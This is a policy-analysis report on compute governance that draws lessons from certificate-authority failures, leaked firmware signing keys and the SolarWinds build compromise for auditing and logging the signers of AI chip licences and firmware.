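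Licences could follow Google's plan for certificates. The authority would put each week's licences in one hash tree and sign only the root, and each chip would receive its licence with an inclusion proof. Over four weeks the HSM would make four signatures instead of more than four thousand, and an auditor could examine each one by hand. If the authority signed a secret fifth tree, the HSM's counter would read five. Chips would also need to require witnesses' countersignatures, because otherwise they would accept the secret tree.

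The most ambitious designs build enforcement into the processor's circuits. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes thousands of small security blocks throughout a chip to stop it from working without authorisation. The blocks could also keep a tamper-resistant record of the work they allowed, which inspectors could compare with the licences in the public log. If a chip had done six weeks' work on four weeks' licences, the difference would need an explanation, even if every signature had a log entry. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that one published design for such a block uses about 9,000 logic gates to verify a signature. The review found no prototype of another possible feature, licences that need several governments' approval.

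New hardware usually takes years to design and manufacture, and replacing the chips already in use takes longer. A signer that waited for the fuller version would leave those chips unprotected in the meantime. It could instead introduce the minimum version first and keep the same approval office, log and auditor when the new chips arrived.

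## What caught certificate authorities' failures

A chip signer on a limited budget would want to know which checks find failures, and how soon. Certificate authorities (CAs) offer the most evidence, because auditors have examined them for more than twenty years and public logs have recorded some of their certificates since 2013. In four well-known cases, people outside both the CA and its audit firm raised the alarm.

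| CA | What it wrongly signed | Who raised the alarm | Time from bad signature to public alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar | At least 531 certificates for an intruder | Internet users in Iran | About 7 weeks, for the Google certificate |
| Symantec | More than 100 test certificates for other people's domains | Google, from a public log | Up to several years |
| WoSign | About 67 backdated certificates | Outside researchers, Google and Mozilla | 7 to 8 months |
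| Fina | 12 certificates for a Cloudflare address | People with no role at Fina or Cloudflare | About 18 months, for the first one |

### DigiNotar

DigiNotar was an audited Dutch certificate authority, and some of its certificates carried government accreditation. On 10 July 2011 an intruder used its systems to sign a certificate covering the sites under google.com. Unknown people then used it to pose as Google and intercept the traffic of internet users in Iran. iTnews' *DigiNotar hack details revealed by Dutch Govt* reports that 298,140 internet addresses were affected.

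Certificate Transparency did not exist yet, so nobody could have found the certificate in a log. Serrano, Hadan and Camp, in *A complete study of P.K.I. (PKI's Known Incidents)*, credit key pinning instead. A browser that uses pinning stores which keys belong to a website and rejects any others, even if a trusted CA has certified them. On 28 August people noticed certificate problems on several Iranian networks, and someone posted the false certificate online. According to the security firm Fox-IT's interim *Operation Black Tulip Report* (2011), the news became public on the evening of 29 August, and DigiNotar revoked the certificate that evening.

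DigiNotar's owner, VASCO, said that DigiNotar detected the intrusion on 19 July, 41 days before the news came out. *Operation Black Tulip* (l33tdawg, 2011), a summary of Fox-IT's findings, dates the break-in to 17 June and its discovery by DigiNotar to "the 19th", which could mean June. On either date, the company did not promptly tell its customers or the authorities. ENISA's *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lists this failure first among three major problems.

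*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reported Fox-IT's final findings on the DigiNotar breach to the Dutch interior ministry. The intruder had controlled all eight servers that issued DigiNotar's certificates, according to Threatpost's *Final Report on DigiNotar Hack Shows Total Compromise of CA Servers*. Investigators identified 531 false certificates but could not rule out others. An intruder with that much control may also be able to change the signer's records, so an auditor relying on those records could not have produced a complete list either. The Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar's certificates, and the company went bankrupt in September 2011.

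### Symantec

Symantec was one of the largest CAs, and outside auditors reported on it every year. SSLMate's *Timeline of Certificate Authority Failures* records that Symantec issued more than 100 test certificates over several years for 76 domains without their owners' agreement. In 2015 Google's log monitor found one for google.com. Google knew which certificates it had ordered, so it could recognise this one as false. Google then required Symantec to log every certificate it issued.

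In 2017 Andrew Ayer, SSLMate's founder, searched the logs and found more than 100 further certificates that Symantec had issued without proper checks. Some were for example.com, whose owner had not authorised them. An investigation uncovered more violations, and in March Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting Symantec's root keys. SSLMate sells log monitoring, so it has an interest in publicising such cases, though its timeline also includes failures that nobody found through a log.

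Mozilla reviewed Symantec's audit reports for December 2014 to November 2015 and found that the auditors had reported several violations, including the test certificates, a failure to review system logs, faults in physical security records, and background checks that Symantec had not renewed. But the auditors reported the test certificates only after Google had found one. Symantec also regularly delivered its reports more than 180 days after the audit, although the rules recommended no more than 90.

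Symantec divided its 2016 audit into two periods. The reports on the first period, which ended in mid-June, repeated many or all of the earlier problems, while the reports on the second were mostly clean. Mozilla suspected that Symantec had split the year to avoid a qualified report covering all of it. The split also made it harder to tell how long the problems had lasted.

### WoSign

Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office audited WoSign, a Chinese CA that held a WebTrust seal. From 1 January 2016, the rules for CAs banned new certificates signed with SHA-1, a hash function that had become too weak. Browser makers planned to enforce the ban by rejecting SHA-1 certificates with a start date after that day, but the CA writes the start date itself. In January 2016 WoSign issued SHA-1 certificates with start dates in December 2015, which would have passed the browsers' check. Mozilla's *CA/WoSign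 Issues* (2016) counts about 67 of them, and another version of the page mentions 62 suspect certificates.

Public logs provided proof that WoSign had backdated three certificates. A log's signed promise to add a certificate carries a timestamp, and the certificate authority can include that promise in the finished certificate. The three certificates had start dates in December but contained log timestamps from after 1 January, which WoSign could not have forged without the log operator's key. Mozilla had strong circumstantial evidence, but no cryptographic proof, that WoSign had backdated others.

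An outsider also obtained a backdated certificate directly. StartCom, a CA that WoSign had bought without announcing it, ran an automated service in which one setting determined who signed the certificate. According to a report on Mozilla's bug tracker, a tester changed this setting from the default, 2, to 1 and received a SHA-1 certificate dated 20 December 2015, long after that date had passed. The Register (2016) describes another certificate, for the Australian payments company Tyro, which entered a log in June 2016 and which Mozilla believed StartCom had backdated.

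The backdating alone would be an unfair test of WoSign's auditor, because a yearly audit that covered January 2016 might not have produced a report until early 2017, after outsiders had found the problem. The auditor's record for 2015 is more damaging. That year, two researchers showed WoSign separate ways to obtain certificates for websites they did not control. One of them, Stephen Schrauger, administered only a medical school's part of a university site but received a certificate for the main site. He then obtained two for GitHub, a site that hosts software, to demonstrate the flaw. According to SSLMate, WoSign did not tell browser makers about either flaw, and its annual audit mentioned neither.

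The Register quotes Mozilla's complaint that the auditors "failed to detect multiple issues they should have detected". Mozilla also records Google's view that a competent auditor should have caught many of WoSign's violations. The audit did document one, as WoSign (2016) pointed out in its defence. In early 2015 the company issued 1,132 SHA-1 certificates valid into 2017, past the recommended limit. WoSign lost its WebTrust seal only after outsiders had exposed its conduct.

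### Fina

A certificate can sit in a public log for many months before anyone acts on it. Fina issued its first certificate for 1.1.1.1, the address of a Cloudflare service that looks up websites' numerical addresses, about 18 months before people publicly raised the alarm in early September 2025. Early reports missed some of the certificates, and Cloudflare's own search brought the total to twelve.

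An attacker who held a certificate's private key and could divert traffic meant for Cloudflare could have read people's lookups or sent them to false websites. Unmitigated Risk adds that such an attacker could steal login sessions and alter software updates in transit. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had done so.

Microsoft's products trusted Fina, and Microsoft requires a positive outside audit of every root key it accepts, so Fina had passed an audit. Its certificates were also in public logs, and Cloudflare had its own monitoring service. But Fina was tiny. Unmitigated Risk counted about 201 unexpired certificates from one of its issuing keys, less than 0.00002% of all unexpired certificates on the web. Anyone who watched the logs mainly for trouble at large CAs had little reason to look at Fina.

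### Malformed certificates and removal by browsers

The four cases are famous because they were serious, so they reveal little about ordinary errors. In *Tracking Certificate Misissuance in the Wild*, Kumar, Wang and colleagues built ZLint, a program that automatically checks certificates against the rules. One test checks that a certificate uses version 3 of the standard format. A draft of the paper describes 224 tests, which the team ran on 240 million certificates from public logs and scans of the internet. They counted a certificate as misissued if it broke a compulsory rule.

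The share of misissued certificates fell from 12.4% in 2012 to 0.02% in the first seven months of 2017. This was partly due to the growth of Let's Encrypt, a free certificate authority (CA) that issues a huge number of certificates with very few errors. The table gives the draft's figures with and without Let's Encrypt, alongside those for three CAs that browsers later stopped trusting.

| Issuer | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017, to July |
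|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WoSign | 0% | 2.5% | 0.3% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| StartCom | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 4.7% | 0.1% |
| Symantec | 0% | 6.7% | 1.2% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| All except Let's Encrypt | 8.4% | 2.9% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| All CAs | 8.4% | 2.9% | 0.5% | 0.04% | 0.02% |

The team concluded that frequent errors are a reasonable sign of a badly run CA. In 2016, all three had error rates more than ten times the average excluding Let's Encrypt. (The draft's text gives a range of two to eight times, which does not match its table.) PROCERT, a small CA that Mozilla removed in 2017, had misissued all 39 of its then-valid certificates.

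The link between misissuance and removal from browsers is weaker than it looks. StartCom's rate in 2017 was below average. GoDaddy kept its place in browsers despite having about 38,000 misissued certificates still in use, more than Symantec, though almost all came from a single mistake in 2012 and 2013. Dozens of small organisations misissued at least 90% of their certificates without being removed. WoSign's high rate in 2016 is also partly circular evidence, because the draft attributes it to the same SHA-1 ban that led WoSign to backdate certificates.

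Automated checks can also produce false positives. The errata to *Tracking Certificate Misissuance in the Wild* explain that bugs in the software gave several CAs falsely high error rates, including D-Trust and the Hungarian firm Microsec, which both reported the mistakes. ZLint also misses forged certificates that are correctly formatted, which the intruder at DigiNotar could have produced.

### Who finds the ordinary failures

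Serrano and colleagues studied failures of every kind, including bad audit reports and break-ins. They read more than 1,300 reports, mostly on Bugzilla, and kept 379 incidents in which the evidence showed a CA or auditor was at fault. The incidents ran from 2001 to January 2019. For each one, they recorded the type, the cause and whether the CA had reported it.

CAs reported only 67 of the 379 incidents (18%). They reported none of the 12 that involved false certificates, and only 5 of the 52 that stemmed from a business decision or from testing. The share they reported rose from 8% in 2017 to 31% in 2018. Another 25 incidents concerned audit reports that were wrong, misleading, late or missing. In two cases from 2018, the recorded cause was that the bad certificates had not been in the sample given to the auditors.

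The study shows that CAs were seldom the first to report an incident, but it does not divide the other 312 incidents among auditors, browser makers and researchers. A newer count, Unmitigated Risk's *Introducing the WebPKI Observatory*, covers 1,690 incidents from 2014 to 2025. Root programmes found 52%, automated outside tools such as log monitors found 14%, and CAs found 9%. The post does not attribute the remaining quarter, and it gives no figure for auditors.

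The blog's author runs the project behind these numbers, and some of them are hard to reconcile. In 2025 Mozilla's team took part in 8% of incident discussions, down from 79% in 2017, and Chrome's took part in 18%. The finding that root programmes discovered 52% of incidents therefore probably reflects earlier years. Otherwise, the programmes must have said nothing further about many of the incidents they found. The post also reports that Microsoft, which trusted Fina, made no recorded comments on any of the 1,690 incidents.

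Failures of governance, such as missed deadlines and broken internal policies, grew from 21% of the Observatory's incidents in 2019 to 60% in 2025. Auditors should be good at finding these, since they compare a CA's policies with its conduct. Mozilla's recent reviews don't show whether they are, because neither counts incidents by who discovered them. Mozilla (2025) counted roughly 160 incidents in the year to May 2025 and grouped them by type of problem. Wilson (2026), in *Root Cause Review of CA Incidents (Jan–Feb 2026)*, examined 141 reports with the help of AI and traced the incidents mainly to faults in how CAs publish compliance information and turn written rules into automatic checks.

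China Financial Certification Authority (CFCA) began serving one file in the wrong format in October 2022. Its report credits a member of the public, Dexter Dopping, with noticing this in December 2025. The mistake was minor, but more than three years of audits had not led CFCA to correct it.

Outsiders can also find faults in a CA's internal procedures if they can see its work. Let's Encrypt publishes the software it runs on, and its rules require a second programmer to approve each change. In June 2025 a developer's change went into a release without that approval. A third party reported the lapse a week later, according to the incident report from ISRG, which runs Let's Encrypt. The CA fixed the problem, which had affected no certificates, about three hours after the report. An auditor would normally check such a control, but might not have looked at that change for months.

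### When audits worked, and when they were told too little

Some audit reports have given browser makers the information they needed. In *Misissuance and BR Audit Statements* (2018), Wayne Thayer, who then helped to run Mozilla's root programme, compared recent reports with the incidents on Bugzilla. He praised Deloitte's report on the CA Entrust for including two of three known issues, and he also praised a qualified report on Telia from Ernst & Young's Danish office.

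Requiring an audit can expose a bad CA even if no audit report is produced and nobody has found a forged certificate. UniCredit, a bank, ran a subordinate CA under Symantec's authority without an audit. Symantec eventually asked for one. According to Mozilla, UniCredit could not produce it, presumably because it could not pass, and kept issuing certificates after Symantec told it to stop. Symantec then revoked UniCredit's authority.

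Other audit reports left out problems they should have listed. Thayer found that Ernst & Young's New York office had given Comodo, a large CA, clean reports for a period with at least half a dozen documented problems. Comodo admitted two months later that it had not told the auditors about them, which it called an oversight. Thayer thought CAs should have to disclose incidents to their auditors, but also that competent auditors should discover them. The CCADB policy now requires audit statements to list incidents.

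A South Korean case raised similar doubts about two audit firms. In 2018 a user called hg5196 reported, in *Distrust the WebTrust Audit of Deloitte Anjin South Korea*, that a government CA had issued certificates covering whole public suffixes. A public suffix is an ending such as .co.uk, under which many unrelated people register websites, so the holder of one such certificate could impersonate any of them. The CA had received WebTrust seals after audits by Ernst & Young's and Deloitte's Korean firms. Another participant, Shinjo Park, found that the CA had revoked several of the bad certificates during Deloitte's audit period. An auditor who had asked about those revocations might have found the problem.

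### Why public counts favour outsiders

These numbers can't show how many failures audits prevented. If a CA buys a second safe because an auditor is coming, no incident occurs and nobody files a report. Logs and monitors also deter misconduct, but they leave more evidence when they catch a bad certificate, because it stays in public view.

Auditors may also find faults that the public never hears about. Thayer complained that audits under the European ETSI standards could not produce a qualified report. Clemens Wanko, replying for ETSI and the auditors, explained that auditors give the CA a detailed confidential report of their findings and issue the public statement only once the CA has fixed any critical problem. Thayer objected that outsiders could not see what the audit had found. A thorough ETSI audit and a careless one could therefore leave the same public record.

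The effect on the numbers could be large. Suppose auditors and outsiders each find 100 faults in a year, and all of the outsiders' discoveries become public but only 20 of the auditors' do. In a study of public records, auditors would then account for 20 of 120 discoveries, or 17%, even though they had made half of them.

Logs also skew the counts, because they make some kinds of failure much easier to find than others. A malformed certificate stays in the log, where anyone can check it with ZLint. Certificates with faulty fields made up 39% of the incidents in the Serrano study. The data probably undercount key custody problems, since outsiders cannot see how an authority guards its keys. When a participant asked Wilson whether Mozilla files key-related incidents in a separate, restricted part of its tracker, he said he had looked only at the ordinary compliance section.

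Scrutiny is also uneven. Kumar and colleagues observed that discussion on Mozilla's forum focused on larger CAs, and Serrano and colleagues suspected that American CAs might attract extra attention. Serrano and colleagues also found that 59 of the 77 root CAs and auditors in their data had never reported an incident themselves, and estimated that tens of incidents were missing from the record as a result.

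Even the records of who found an incident can be misleading. ANF AC's 2026 audit produced three findings, which the CA filed late as three incidents. A comment from Chrome's team led to a fourth report, about the lateness, and ANF AC names that comment as the source. Someone tallying incidents by source would count the fourth as the root programme's discovery, though it began with an auditor's work. One outside discovery can also lead to several reports, because the CCADB guidelines require a new report whenever research into one incident reveals another with a different cause.

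Because of these biases, we cannot say that outsiders find more failures than auditors do overall. The biases matter less for a narrower conclusion, that outsiders have been better at finding certificates that should not exist. In the Symantec, WoSign and Korean cases, auditors had the chance to find bad certificates from the period they examined, but other people reported the problems.

### What each case implies for a chip signer

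Key pinning helped against DigiNotar because the false certificate contained a key that Google did not use. Firmware signed with a stolen key would pass a chip's check because its signature would be valid, so detecting it would take some other clue, such as a missing log entry. DigiNotar also could not list everything it had signed, a failure that would be worse for a chip signer. A signer that did not know which firmware an intruder had signed could not block those files one by one. It would have to replace the key, which chips already sold hold in permanent memory. Keeping a copy of the signing record on someone else's computers could let the signer identify the files and avoid replacing the key.

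Google caught Symantec because it could compare the log with the certificates it had ordered. At a chip signer, only the approval office has a comparable list, so an outside monitor should receive that list directly. Symantec's audit was split into separate periods, which is a reason for the regulator to set the audit dates. The regulator could also require the auditor to state when each violation began and ended, so that changing the audit period could not hide how long a violation lasted.

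WoSign lied about when it signed certificates, and a signer of chip licences could do the same. Suppose a government bans licences for a certain company from 1 March. A regulator's employee could sign one on 5 March and date it 28 February. The log's timestamp would expose the false date, because a different organisation supplies it. But only three of WoSign's certificates contained a timestamp that proved the fraud. Chips would need to reject any licence without proof of logging, and the rules would need to use the log's date instead of the signer's.

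The Fina case shows that a named person should be responsible for reading every log entry, however unimportant it looks. A chip log would be small enough for that. The monitor should also get an alert for any entry that has an unfamiliar format or is for an unknown device, since a filter built for normal entries may miss the ones that matter most.

### Data that would settle the dispute

The easiest step would be to count the existing incident reports. Recent CA reports give the dates when the problem began, came to light and ended, as well as the source of the disclosure. Someone could sort the reports by type of failure and compare how long auditors, log readers and the CAs themselves took to find the problems. The report form would need another field for who first discovered the fault, because someone else may have disclosed it.

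Auditors' confidential findings would fill the largest gap in the evidence on what caught CAs' failures. Mozilla will soon be able to request detailed audit reports, and it could use them to publish yearly totals without naming CAs. The totals would include how many faults auditors found and how many of those had already appeared on Bugzilla. A regulator of chip firmware signers could require the same totals from the first year.

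The overlap between the faults that two methods find can also help estimate how many both have missed. Suppose auditors find 40 faults and outsiders find 50, and 10 are on both lists. The auditors have caught 10 of the outsiders' 50, or 20%. If they catch the same share of all faults, there are about 200 in total. The two groups have found 80 of these between them, so about 120 remain undiscovered. Ecologists use this method to count animals. It assumes that the two searches are independent and that every fault is equally easy to find. Auditors and log readers look in such different places that each type of failure would need a separate estimate.

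A regulator could test these checks most directly by planting harmless faults. With the agreement of a few senior managers, it could have the signer issue a licence that nobody approved for a chip that does not exist, leave a backup key for a decoy system in the wrong cabinet, and put a harmless hidden function in test firmware. The regulator would then record who found each fault and how many days it took. Because it would know about every fault in advance, it could also count those that nobody found, including the kinds that leave no public trace.

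## Whether the lessons of web certificates carry over to chip firmware

Outsiders could find false website certificates because certificates are short, public and written in a standard format, and because a website's owner usually knows which ones are false. Chip licences share most of these features but firmware shares few, so the record of certificate authorities (CAs) is a better guide to overseeing licences than to overseeing firmware. For firmware, cases of leaked keys and tampered updates in ordinary computing are closer evidence.

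### Certificates, firmware and licences compared

The table assumes licences of the kind that Petrie describes, and a million chips that each receive one a week.

| | Website certificates | Chip firmware | Chip licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signers | Dozens of organisations | One for each chip maker | Probably one regulator, or a few acting together |
| Signed files | Millions a day | Perhaps a few dozen a year | About 143,000 a day |
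| Contents | A short file in a standard format | A whole program | Three numbers and a signature |
| Who suffers from a bad one | The website's owner and visitors | The chip's owner, or the regulator if it removes a restriction | The regulator and the public |
| Who can recognise a bad one | The website's owner | The maker, if it never released the file; otherwise only skilled analysts | The office that approves licences |
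| Are the devices online? | Almost always | Often, but some owners keep chips offline | Often, but some owners keep chips offline |
| How long a bad one works | Until it expires, usually within months | Until the chip's rollback counter passes it | Until the chip uses it or a licence with a higher number |

A program can check licences as easily as certificates. ZLint can check certificates automatically because they all follow one format, and a similar program could flag a licence with an excessive allowance, a device ID that the maker never assigned, or a number out of sequence. It would miss a forged licence that obeyed every rule, so the monitor would also need the approval office's list of approvals. Thousands of website owners watch for certificates in their own names, but a licence scheme may have only one approval office. If its staff were corrupt, nobody else would have a list to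 compare with theirs.

If a regulator signed every licence itself, researchers would also have no other signers to compare it with. With web certificates, they could see that WoSign made far more errors than other CAs.

A firmware log has so few entries that one person could read a year's worth in an afternoon, but judging a release still requires skilled analysis of the file. Each signature also carries higher stakes, because a forged firmware image can run on every chip of a given model, whereas a forged licence works on only one chip.

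Petrie's licence has no expiry date, so the owner can use it at any time, even though it allows only about a week of work. Licences are therefore less safe, compared with firmware, than the one-week limit makes them seem. Suppose a chip has used licence 40 and a smuggler holds forgeries numbered 41 to 92. He has about a year of running time, which he can start whenever he likes. The chip would reject all 52 forgeries if it had already accepted a genuine licence numbered 93, but smuggled chips don't receive genuine licences. Adding an expiry date would help only if the chip had a clock that its owner could not turn back.

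Browser makers can have browsers reject a bad certificate soon after someone finds it. Petrie wants licensing to also work for chips with no network connection, and suggests that their owners could email the device IDs to the regulator. An offline chip would keep accepting files signed with a stolen key until its owner installed an update, and a smuggler would never install one. Finding a bad signature therefore helps less with chips than on the web, so it matters more that chips reject unlogged files in the first place.

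### Leaked Boot Guard keys

Intel Boot Guard is a form of secure boot for personal computers. Fuses in the computer's chipset hold the hash of the manufacturer's public key.

In spring 2023 a ransomware gang broke into MSI, a computer maker, and published 1.5 terabytes of its files. Alex Matrosov, who runs the firmware security company Binarly, found Boot Guard private keys among them. He issued a public warning on 5 May, roughly one or two months after the break-in (ServeTheHome, *Intel Boot Guard OEM Private Key Allegedly Leaked*). Dark Reading's *Leak of Intel Boot Guard Keys Could Have Security Repercussions for Years* dates the attack to March, while *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025) dates it to April.

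Matrosov and Pagani count four leaked Boot Guard keys, which affected 116 MSI devices, and 27 other leaked firmware signing keys. Binarly's *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023) had put the number of products affected by the Boot Guard keys at 166. Binarly compared the firmware on MSI's website with earlier releases and concluded that nobody had planted malicious code in it. That check covered only MSI's own downloads, and a thief could deliver forged firmware by another route.

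Clevo, which makes laptops that other brands sell, accidentally included two Boot Guard private keys in a firmware update package that anyone could download. Some files in the package stored the keys unencrypted. Matrosov and Pagani write that Thierry Laurion told Binarly about the package in March 2025. Binarly then found 15 firmware images for Gigabyte computers that relied on the same keys. Some affected devices had received updates only a few months earlier, according to Binarly's *Boot Guard cannot be trusted on multiple Clevo-based devices* (2025).

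The public warning took longer. The CERT Coordination Center, which passes reports of security flaws to manufacturers, began notifying companies on 26 March. Its *Clevo UEFI firmware embedded BootGuard keys compromising Clevo's implementation of BootGuard* (2025) appeared more than six months later, on 13 October, and gives 24 June as the date the center notified Clevo itself. Clevo had reportedly withdrawn the package by October but had not announced a fix.

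A leaked firmware key may be impossible to replace. Matrosov and Pagani found that some firmware released in 2025 still depended on Boot Guard keys from the earlier leaks, because manufacturers cannot easily change a key's hash once they have fused it into the hardware. AI chip makers that store their keys in permanent memory would face the same problem.

An auditor could have looked for keys outside an HSM at both companies, but reading written procedures would not have been enough. Binarly's *Dissecting Intel's Explanation of Key Usage in Integrated Firmware Images (IFWI)* argues that a manufacturer may have perfect documentation and still ignore it, so somebody has to check the products that customers receive. At Clevo, that could have meant unpacking an update and searching it for private keys.

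Outsiders found both leaks in files that anyone could obtain. If a thief had kept the keys to himself, Laurion and Matrosov would have had nothing to find, so these cases make outside monitoring look more reliable than it is.

### Keys that nobody should have trusted

American Megatrends (AMI), which supplies firmware to computer makers, included test keys in its sample code. Several were named "DO NOT TRUST - AMI Test PK". Manufacturers were supposed to replace these keys, but many shipped products that still relied on them. The keys served as the Platform Key, the master key for UEFI Secure Boot, which checks the software that starts a computer's operating system.

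Binarly noticed one of these names in 2024 while adding a feature to its scanner. Binarly's *PKfail Untrusted Platform Keys Undermine Secure Boot on UEFI Ecosystem* reports 22 untrusted keys in more than 10% of the firmware images it scanned, affecting almost 900 device models. The affected firmware dated from May 2012 to June 2024. One private key was on GitHub from January to June 2023, in a file protected by an easily guessed four-character password.

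The key's name contained the warning for 12 years, and anyone who extracted the key from a computer could have read it. Outsiders eventually found the problem, but they had no duty to look, and apparently nobody had searched systematically. An auditor could have spotted it without special skill by taking one computer off the production line and reading the name of its master key.

This failure was easier to repair than the Boot Guard leaks, and publicity worked, because manufacturers could change the key. The CERT Coordination Center pointed owners to firmware updates and to a tool from Microsoft and its partners that replaces the test keys. The number of affected devices fell after Binarly disclosed the problem in July 2024, and Matrosov and Pagani reported in October 2025 that they had found almost no affected firmware released that year.

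The processor maker AMD had a related problem in microcode, the code that controls a processor's lowest-level operations. AMD's signature check relied on an example key that NIST had printed in a public document, and AMD reused that key from an early Zen 1 processor until at least Zen 4. Google researchers discovered the mistake and were able to create microcode updates that the processors accepted as genuine. Nobody had stolen anything, so inspecting the safe and the HSM would not have revealed the flaw. An auditor could have found it by asking how AMD had generated each key that the check used.

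### Stolen keys that people used

Nvidia learned on 23 February 2022 that intruders had entered its network. The Lapsus$ group then published stolen files, including two certificates for signing Windows software and their private keys. By 5 March, researchers had found malware signed with the certificates and were sharing search terms for finding more in VirusTotal, a large collection of suspicious files, according to Threatpost.

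Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware* reports that both leaked Nvidia certificates had expired, one in 2014 and the other in 2018. Windows still loaded drivers signed with them. ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* traces this to looser rules for certificates issued before 29 July 2015. An auditor might have asked why Nvidia still had private keys it no longer needed. If Windows had required proof of logging, attackers would have had to record each file in a public log before Windows would load it.

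These certificates were for Windows software, not for the firmware that Nvidia's chips check at startup. But TechTarget's *Hackers using stolen Nvidia certificates to sign malware* (2022) reports that the thieves demanded an end to limits Nvidia had placed on cryptocurrency mining with its graphics cards. Smugglers would have at least as strong a reason to want the keys to an AI chip's licence check.

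Microsoft lost a key that it used to sign login tokens rather than code. These tokens are digital passes that let users into their email. A hacking group that investigators linked to China used the key to forge tokens and enter the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the American commerce secretary. *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, gives the fullest account of how this happened.

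Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. It replaced such keys by hand, but stopped doing so in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage. It had no automatic alert for old keys, so this one still worked in 2023. An auditor who compared active keys with their retirement dates could have found the overdue key two years before the known intrusion.

The State Department found the intrusion through an alert its staff had written to search a log of mailbox access. Only customers who paid for a premium service could get that log. The alert flagged unusual activity in mid-June 2023, about a month after the first access that Microsoft identified. The activity looked like a moderate problem, and similar alerts had been false alarms. Microsoft did not discover until 26 June that someone was forging tokens with Microsoft's own key.

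The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that Microsoft would probably have stopped or exposed the attack if it had checked for tokens that did not match its own way of generating them. Comparing the tokens in use with a record of those issued would have worked on the same principle as an enforced log, though the record could have stayed private.

Microsoft's email service also had a flaw in how it checked signatures, which let the stolen key, meant only for personal accounts, open business and government accounts too. Separate keys for firmware and licences would protect an AI chip only if the chip's code enforced which key could sign what.

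Microsoft still did not know how the thieves had obtained the key when the review ended in March 2024, and it lacked the logs to find out. In September 2023 it had published a probable explanation. It soon realised this was inaccurate but did not correct it until six months later, after repeated questions from the investigators. A chip signer should therefore keep its custody records for years. It should also be required to correct a false account of an incident by a deadline.

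### The update that SolarWinds signed itself

SolarWinds sold Orion, a program that companies and governments used to manage their computer networks. Intruders, whom MITRE ATT&CK's *SolarWinds Compromise* identifies as the group APT29, inserted a back door into Orion while SolarWinds' own systems were building it. The intruders didn't need to steal the signing key, because SolarWinds signed the altered program itself and distributed it as a normal update.

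SolarWinds traced the earliest suspicious activity to September 2019. The intruders appear to have made harmless changes to the October 2019 release to test whether they could alter a build. They began adding the back door on 20 February 2020 and removed it from SolarWinds' systems in June. *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020), by FireEye, the security company that discovered the attack, dates one signed copy of the back door to 24 March. FireEye published its findings on 13 December, nearly nine months later.

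SolarWinds later identified two earlier customer inquiries that may have concerned the same attack. It had investigated the first with the customer and two outside security companies but did not find the cause. The second came in November 2020, and SolarWinds again failed to recognise the back door. Outside monitoring eventually found it, but skilled investigators may have already seen its symptoms without recognising them.

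The next table compares the six main cases. None of the signers had to log its signatures, so the audit and log columns are judgements about what a competent auditor or an enforced log could have done.

| Case | Delay before discovery or warning | Periodic audit | Enforced log | Outside monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSI | One or two months after the break-in | Perhaps, if the auditor found keys outside an HSM | Would not reveal the theft, but would expose forged firmware | Yes, once the gang had published the files |
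| Clevo | Unknown before Laurion's report, then more than six months to the CERT warning | Probably, if the auditor searched an update package | Would not reveal the leak, but would expose forged firmware | Yes |
| PKfail | 12 years after the first affected firmware | Yes, if the auditor examined a finished computer | No, because the manufacturers released the firmware deliberately | Yes, but very late |
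| Nvidia | About ten days after Nvidia noticed the break-in | Perhaps, if the auditor asked about expired keys | Yes, once someone signed malware | Yes |
| Microsoft | About a month after the first known use | Yes, if the auditor checked retirement dates | Yes, if the email service rejected tokens with no record of issue | Yes, by a customer |
| SolarWinds | Nearly nine months after one known signature | Unlikely, if the auditor checked only keys and approvals | No | Yes, after two failed inquiries |

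An enforced log works against stray signatures, meaning those made outside the signer's normal process. A thief using MSI's keys would have had to create an entry that MSI did not recognise. SolarWinds, however, would have recognised its update because it intended to release the file, so even a comparison of the three counts would have found nothing wrong.

### What a log adds after a tampered build

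Logging every Orion release would still have given investigators a fixed list of what SolarWinds had signed. The intruders removed the back door from the company's systems months before anyone noticed it, but they could not have removed the old hashes from a public log. Once FireEye identified one bad file, customers could have checked whether their copies matched it or another suspect release. A log would also have made Binarly's check of MSI's firmware more reliable. Binarly compared new firmware with old releases from MSI's website, and an intruder who controlled such a site could replace both. Logged hashes would have shown whether anyone had changed the old files.

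Rebuilding each release from its source could have exposed the tampering itself. The malicious code entered during the build, so a separate team building from clean source on clean machines should have produced a different file from the one released.

If a second team had rebuilt the October 2019 release from source, it could have noticed the intruders' test changes about four months before the back door appeared. This assumes that the intruders left the source alone and that two clean builds would have matched exactly. Getting builds to match takes careful preparation, since even an embedded date can change the hash. An AI chip maker that kept its source secret could hire a laboratory to rebuild its firmware in confidence. The laboratory would need its own build machines, because if the maker's machines were infected, a rebuild on them could reproduce the back door.

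### Evidence from logs in use

Several firmware and software logs now operate, so their operators could show how often logging exposes a bad release. transparency.dev lists six adopters, including Google's Pixel phones and the Sigsum project, but does not say how many misused keys their logs have revealed. For 2025 and 2026, the most useful figures would be:

- how many entries a signer did not recognise, and how many of those came from a stolen key instead of a staff error;
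- how many validly signed files people found in use without a log entry;
- how many releases with a back door entered a log as normal, and how long each went unnoticed;
- how many rebuilds failed to match, and how many of those failures had an innocent cause.

The first two figures would test whether logs expose signatures that should not have been made. The third would show how often a SolarWinds-style attack succeeds, and the fourth would show whether rebuilding the firmware is practical enough to catch one. Operators should also report whether devices refused unlogged files, because someone who has stolen a signing key has no reason to use a voluntary log.

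A clean record over two years would prove little. Suppose each signer has a 5% chance each year of suffering a serious key theft or tampered build. Ten signers would suffer one such incident every two years on average, but the chance of none in a given two years would be about 36% (0.95<sup>20</sup>). Their logs would then show no attacks, whether or not logging worked.

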